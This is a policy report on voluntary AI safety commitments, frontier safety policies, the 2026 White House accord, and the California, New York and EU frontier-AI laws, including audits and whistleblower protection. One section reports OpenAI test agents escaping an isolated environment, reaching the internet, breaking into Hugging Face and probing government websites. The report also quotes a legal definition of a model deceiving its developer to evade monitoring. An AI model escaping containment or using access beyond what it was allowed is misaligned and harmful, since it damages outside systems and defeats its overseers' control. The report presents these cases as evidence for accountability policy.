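Companies made firmer promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

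This part of the promise could be checked because it required companies to publish a document by a deadline. About a dozen of the 20 published something around the time of the Paris summit. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six. More than a year after the deadline, Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework, and Mistral had not published a full one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The other part of the promise, to stop if a model crosses certain thresholds, is much harder to assess because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

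### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Few safety promises have included a number, and keeping this one would have left the company with less computing power each day for serving customers.

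The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100,000 chips by then, for example, it owed the team 20,000, which would be only 2% of its stock if that later grew to a million. The announcement also didn't specify whether the team would get its share at once or spread over the four years.

Nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its chips, so the evidence comes from people who worked there. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to getting the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its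 requests.

Some of those people may have had grievances, and anonymous accounts deserve caution. But OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing one figure and did not. On the available evidence, the promise was specific and had a time limit of a sort, but nobody was in place to verify it, and it failed within a year.

### How graders mark safety policies

The most elaborate promises are frontier safety policies, in which a company sets out which capabilities in a model will trigger which safeguards. In 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best practices already found in the other policies would score 52%, 17 points more than the highest-scoring company.

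In nearly all the policies, companies didn't quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify a level of capability at which they would pause development. Without these limits, an assessor has no clear standard on either point for judging a company's conduct.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, it gathered public evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and surveyed them all, receiving five responses. It sorted the material under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall result and four of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme dangers from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

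| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | F |
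| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | F |

The top three companies all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. Publishing a document is easier for a developer than preparing for a system it can't control.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. Reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds had no practical effect.

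There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the grades. The institute had to take official company reports as truthful, and it often could not distinguish a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The SaferAI and institute assessments also aren't independent of each other, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its column on safety frameworks.

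The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, a finding that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention because its pledge had been the clearest.

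### How Anthropic rewrote its stopping rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed at each level to keep the risk acceptable. For example, if a model could give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against theft and misuse to a standard called ASL-3. Anthropic promised that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

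Anthropic would clearly have breached this rule if it had kept training or selling a model above the threshold without the required safeguards. Compliance was harder to verify because Anthropic ran most of the tests and interpreted all of them. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model it placed under ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by certain employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

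Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the stopping rule. Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", Firstpost reported. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps, report on its models' risks every three to six months, and keep up with its competitors' safety efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary of a TIME exclusive. The policy also has new sections on how Anthropic selects outside reviewers for the risk reports and what access they get.

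Anthropic has kept part of its commitment to pause. According to Mentat (2026), it will now delay development only if it judges itself to be the leader of the race, and TIME reported that its leaders must also consider the risk of catastrophe significant.

Anthropic's old rule required it to stop if it trained a model that needed safeguards it hadn't built yet. Under the new rule, Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead of its rivals and, if so, whether the danger is significant. If a rival is level with it, it has made no promise to wait.

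Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that commitments by one company alone no longer made sense in those conditions. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years, and that the new version would make the company's decisions more transparent.

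There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the others set the pace, and the public may end up with the same dangerous capabilities from a company that tests less. The old policy was also hard to apply, because it required the company to stop at a level of risk that was difficult to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, concedes that it had proved very unclear how much risk various models carried, especially in biology, and that governments had been painfully slow.

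Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic has given up barriers and now relies on its own judgment of which arguments are reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge.

Competition is the weakest of the company's reasons, because the rule was meant to hold up under competitive pressure. Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google when it made the promise in 2023.

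The new condition has another defect if several developers adopt it. When two companies are level, neither is the leader, so neither has promised to stop, even if both would gladly stop together. The condition would therefore work when one company is well ahead but fail in a close race. The public needs it most in a close race, because that is the dangerous kind in most of the race models.

Judged by the four questions, the new policy is better than the old one in some respects. It requires a report every three to six months, and its use of outside reviewers is a step towards verification. The Future of Life Institute's index lists both the detailed framework and the commitment to outside audits among Anthropic's strengths. But the company removed the part that could have become expensive. When it restricted Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks later, it showed that it was still willing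 to hold a model back, but outsiders could no longer point to a general rule that obliged it to.

Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to the policy must also keep track of its changes. The changelog in the July version lists three revisions in the policy's first two years and five more between February and July 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones, but lists none for version 3.0, which dropped the stopping rule.

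### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. Five of the six executives run their companies, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI instead of Sam Altman, as Infosecurity Magazine, NDTV Profit (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* report. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

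The accord describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside.
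- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal analysis, points out that banks, hospitals and listed companies already use outside auditors, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The accord, by contrast, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles".

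At first the accord had no dates either. On 3 December officials met the companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, and they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), it will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then.

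These dates make the accord much easier to check. From 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that has none has broken its promise. But the companies must have auditors a month before they must have standards, which they write themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies could therefore meet every date in the accord before any auditor reports a finding.

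The accord will conflict with the signatories' commercial interests when an auditor finds that a control doesn't work in a model about to go on sale. They agreed to fix such problems, but not to delay the release while they do so. Until such a case arises, the accord is untested.

Other federal arrangements are even harder to judge because outsiders can't compare a company's conduct with rules they haven't read. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August the main developers met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for such models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rules were not made public, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

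### Staff as witnesses

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company has kept its promises, because they know how many chips the safety team received and how long the tests ran. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

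Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause, told former staff that it would not enforce the old agreements, and said that it had never taken back anyone's shares. That may be true, but the threat could have kept former staff quiet without being carried out. The practice is not limited to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

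The dispute became public in the same weeks as the story about the missing computing power, and it helps explain why Fortune's sources wanted to stay anonymous. An assessor who hears no complaints from a company's former staff should first check whether they are free to complain.

By 2026 many more employees were speaking up while still in their jobs. A public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures from people at frontier companies by 28 July, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories included 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees when it went public that autumn, so about a tenth of its staff had signed. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

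In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month described a surge of public attention to the risk. Digital Market Reports recorded that David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October, calling its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, which outsiders use to check its promises. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

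Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than a statement because the person gives up a job. Besides resigning, Coxon pledged to donate his shares, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. But these acts show only what one person believes, and Coxon's warning is partly a forecast, which nobody can check against a company's files. Robinson's complaint about culture would be stronger if it included a specific case, such as managers altering a report.

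On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged colleagues to quit in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The argument for leaving is strongest where a company's reputation depends on its safety staff. Their presence reassures customers, regulators and new recruits, and much of their work improves the product. Because such researchers are scarce, their leaving harms the company in a way that no shareholder or trustee can, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

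One reason for safety researchers to stay at AI companies is that research on the newest models requires access to them, and a few companies hold most of them. A researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less worried, and can no longer see whether the company keeps its promises. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, and he also judged current models to be low-risk. Someone who holds both views can reasonably think that the important work is still ahead and that it is better to be inside the company to do it.

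The events of 2024 offer evidence both for and against resigning in protest. The public learned that OpenAI had not given Leike's team the computing power it promised, and former staff regained the freedom to speak, only because people had left and talked. But Leike's departure did not make OpenAI keep its promise, and the company did not rebuild his team. The case for staying depends largely on whether employees would ever use their leverage. An employee can test that privately by writing down which specific act by the company would make them resign, and rereading the note a year later.

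### Cheap talk or a first draft of the law

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. Such messages can still be informative when sender and listener want the same thing, but the listener should ignore them where their interests conflict. On this reading, a company will keep the promises that already suit it and drop the rest once keeping them hurts its interests.

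Much of the record suggests that companies keep inexpensive promises more readily than costly ones. Companies did set up schemes to reward people who find flaws, and these schemes are inexpensive and improve the product. OpenAI's computing pledge and Anthropic's stopping rule, the commitments that could have cost significant money or time, did not last in their original form.

A competing view is that companies' promises can serve as drafts of later law. Legislators who know little about AI can adopt a practice that companies have already shown to be workable, and companies find it awkward to oppose a duty they have publicly accepted. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with persuading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and notes that California and New York then put the idea of a safety framework into law. In 2023, Biden similarly followed the White House commitments with an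 order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves the contents largely to them. It omits the most demanding clause of the draft, a requirement to stop at a given level of danger. Anthropic removed its own stopping rule less than two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this.

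Promises can also delay legislation. A government that prefers not to regulate can point to a signed accord as proof that the industry is regulating itself, as Trump did with the September accord. The signatories accepted, however, that it might later make sense to turn their commitments into laws or regulations.

Specific promises are useful even when companies break them. Leike's complaint was strong because OpenAI had promised a specific figure, and Anthropic's change made headlines because its original rule had been clear. DeepSeek had published no framework, so it drew no such headlines. Critics who punish only broken promises therefore encourage companies to make vague promises or none. The Future of Life Institute's graders partly correct for this by giving failing grades to companies that promise nothing, and Anthropic still came first in the institute's index after its retreat.

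Some promises made in the autumn of 2026 have already led to action. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced by early December that it was admitting independent evaluators in at least some form, as Altman had promised in September. Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier listed five things that AI legislation should contain and the steps Anthropic had taken towards them without waiting for Congress. A company that asks for its own promise to become law is giving up the freedom to rewrite it later, which a company that didn't mean its promise would avoid. But the request is easy to make, so the better evidence will be whether Anthropic and the other signatories support a particular bill that would bind them to the four layers.

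## Requiring disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

Putting safety requirements in a statute prevents developers from rewriting them at will, as they can with their own policies. Legislators have so far been cautious. The main laws on frontier models in the United States and Europe mostly require developers to publish their safety rules, describe their tests and report serious accidents, and they usually let the company decide whether to release a model.

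### How disclosure is supposed to change conduct

Disclosure by an AI company works only if somebody learns a fact, understands it, and has both a reason and a means to reward or punish the company. Restaurant hygiene grades work this way. Customers see the grade at the door, understand it and can eat elsewhere. The owner expects this and cleans the kitchen. An AI company's business customers can change supplier, its investors can sell their shares, and its staff can object or resign. Courts can treat a published test result as proof that the company knew of a danger, and legislators can pass a stricter law.

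Reporting requirements can fail at several points. The company may not notice an incident, or the event may fall outside the legal definition of one. The report may go to a government office that must keep it confidential. Readers may not be able to tell a good test from a poor one. Even people who understand the report may not act on it if the harm falls on somebody else.

A duty to report also gives a company a reason to hide bad news. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and legal fees, and a concealed incident has a one-in-five chance of coming out. If it comes out, the company loses the same $50 million and also pays a fine. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the fine is more than $200 million. A smaller fine would be enough if concealment made the scandal worse, as it often does.

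### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

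- publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights, and then follow that framework;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, including the results and how far outsiders took part;
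- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

These assessments concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

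Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. A large developer can also face the penalty for breaking its own framework or making materially misleading statements about its compliance, which gives its promises some legal force.

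In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, much stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists provisions of that bill that are missing from SB 53: yearly audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with a $1 billion computing cost, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

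The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the group argued OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The attorney general's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It sued OpenAI in November, but over a different event and under older law.

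New York's version has no enforcement record because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. They adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

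New York kept two features that could make its law stronger in practice. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules, so the state may be able to tighten some requirements without passing a new law.

The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller models. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without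 undue delay.

Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others must show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It also calls for signatories to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

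The Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the starting date for these fines. The Commission has therefore had its full powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. It can also demand documents, examine a model itself and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market, which neither American law allows.

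### What the fines amount to

Anthropic had revenue of roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Law | Largest fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3m | About 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | About 11 days, or $2bn |

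The European figure is for assumed annual sales of $68 billion, or four quarters at the same rate. But the Act bases the ceiling on turnover in the preceding financial year, so for a fast-growing company the ceiling lags behind current sales. If sales had quadrupled since that year, the ceiling would be about $500 million.

The American fines are too small to deter anyone by themselves. A developer that saved $1 billion by skipping three months of testing promised in its framework would have to commit 1,000 violations before SB 53's penalties matched the saving. The statute doesn't specify what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could perhaps count each missing test or misleading statement separately, but would be unlikely to reach 1,000.

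A developer that breaks the law risks more than a fine. If a court found that it had misled the public about a catastrophic risk, its business customers would worry, its investors would have grounds to ask questions, and its insurer might raise its premiums. The American laws rely on these reactions, which are weakest where the harm falls on people who do no business with the company.

### The agents that reached outside systems

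The largest test of incident reporting so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI acknowledged the attack and later called it a "warning shot". On 4 August a group of state attorneys general complained in a letter to the company that it had not confirmed that the environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the incident for a week. If the sources were right, even a strict reporting deadline would have achieved little at first, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident.

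OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity elsewhere and disclosed in late September that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It told the affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. When state attorneys general wrote to Congress to ask for regulation, they cited reports of critical incidents at "multiple frontier AI labs", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

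SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The law's definition of a critical safety incident shows why. There are four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm on the scale of a catastrophe;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
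- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody does not fit the first three categories well, and the fourth leaves room to dispute what the test was for and how much the danger grew. Wiener has called this gap a mistake. On paper, the European code avoids it by counting a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident whether or not anyone is hurt.

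The public's knowledge of the attack therefore comes from OpenAI's own publications, journalists and investigators rather than from a report required by SB 53. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and been exempt from public records requests. The office will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it can also leave customers, investors and most legislators unaware of incidents they might otherwise respond to.

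OpenAI's openness did not spare it from legal action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena in late September and sued on 16 November. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair business practices by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office also complains that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents. Although Bonta is suing over the testing rather than the disclosure, other developers might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. If a state ignored everything companies admitted, though, there would be no reason to read their reports. It would be better to make companies lose more by concealing incidents than by disclosing them, and a fine of $1 million is too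 small to do that.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Other disclosures are meant to warn people earlier, and METR published an outside check of one such disclosure in November 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research enough to make two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. The threshold matters because later models could improve too fast for people to check them.

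In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

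The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would not have guessed that the company was so close to its threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

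METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on the same day. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

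The team submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions also distorted the debate. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that one unusually large training run had caused a one-off jump in the scores, and that without it the speed-up was only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had left visible. Both points may be right, but outsiders cannot settle the matter without the missing pages.

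Even so, the assessment improved the public record. Within days Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold, given its current rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Rodriguez notes that the company had announced no specific response and was still evaluating the implications. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, and a lawsuit could cost far more than any fine under SB 53.

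### Who chooses the auditor and what happens next

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, but it did receive free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. It used them mostly for data analysis. METR's home page also lists access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Free tokens are a much weaker incentive than a fee. Access matters more, because an evaluator can do little if a company denies it access, and both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

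An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less. Judging whether an AI system is safe is harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits would have even more room to be lenient.

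A common fund for AI audits would be easy to design. Each large developer could pay a fee in proportion to its revenue, and a public body could assign the auditors. The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to examine a model. California took a smaller step in September 2026 with two laws, one creating a framework for independent audits and the other setting up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Wiener had predicted in February that audit rules might return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026), so they came back sooner than he expected.

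Finding qualified people is a harder problem. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists the jobs its contributors have taken since working on it. One has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Nothing suggests that any of them behaved badly, but in a field this small it will be hard to find auditors who have never worked for a developer and don't hope to.

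The terms of access have improved quickly. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter METR review that relied only on the company's own risk report, though it removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The same month, Anthropic announced three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. At the highest level, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer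 data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under its new terms, but no law prevents it from withdrawing those terms after an embarrassing report. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to give them any particular access.

An unfavourable finding has few automatic consequences. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic published another report in August, but no rule required it to stop anything in the meantime. The auditors promised in the White House accord will have no power to stop a release either.

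An audit would have more effect if a bad result triggered a specific duty. For example, a developer could be required to correct the fault or publish its reasons for disagreeing within 30 days, and the auditor could send the full finding to a regulator at the same time. Managers would then know the consequences of failing before the audit began.

### Protection for staff who report

Employees may know things that a company did not show its auditors. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous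 reports, update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who sees that the safety team never received its promised chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but the law doesn't mention journalists. It would have stopped OpenAI from using an exit agreement to prevent safety staff from going to the attorney general, but not necessarily from using one to prevent them from criticising the company in the press.

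European whistleblower protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They also protect people who go straight to the press in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

The cost of these measures is modest for the companies they cover. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Even at $1 million a year, that is $500,000, equal to four minutes of Anthropic's sales. The estimate leaves out the time of Anthropic's own staff, including two of its best-informed researchers, who met METR often. Audits would be far more expensive if a release had to wait for them, but they needn't delay one unless they find a problem. The $500 million threshold spares start-ups the heaviest duties. Companies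 also complain that rules differ between states, which is one argument for a federal law that would override SB 53.

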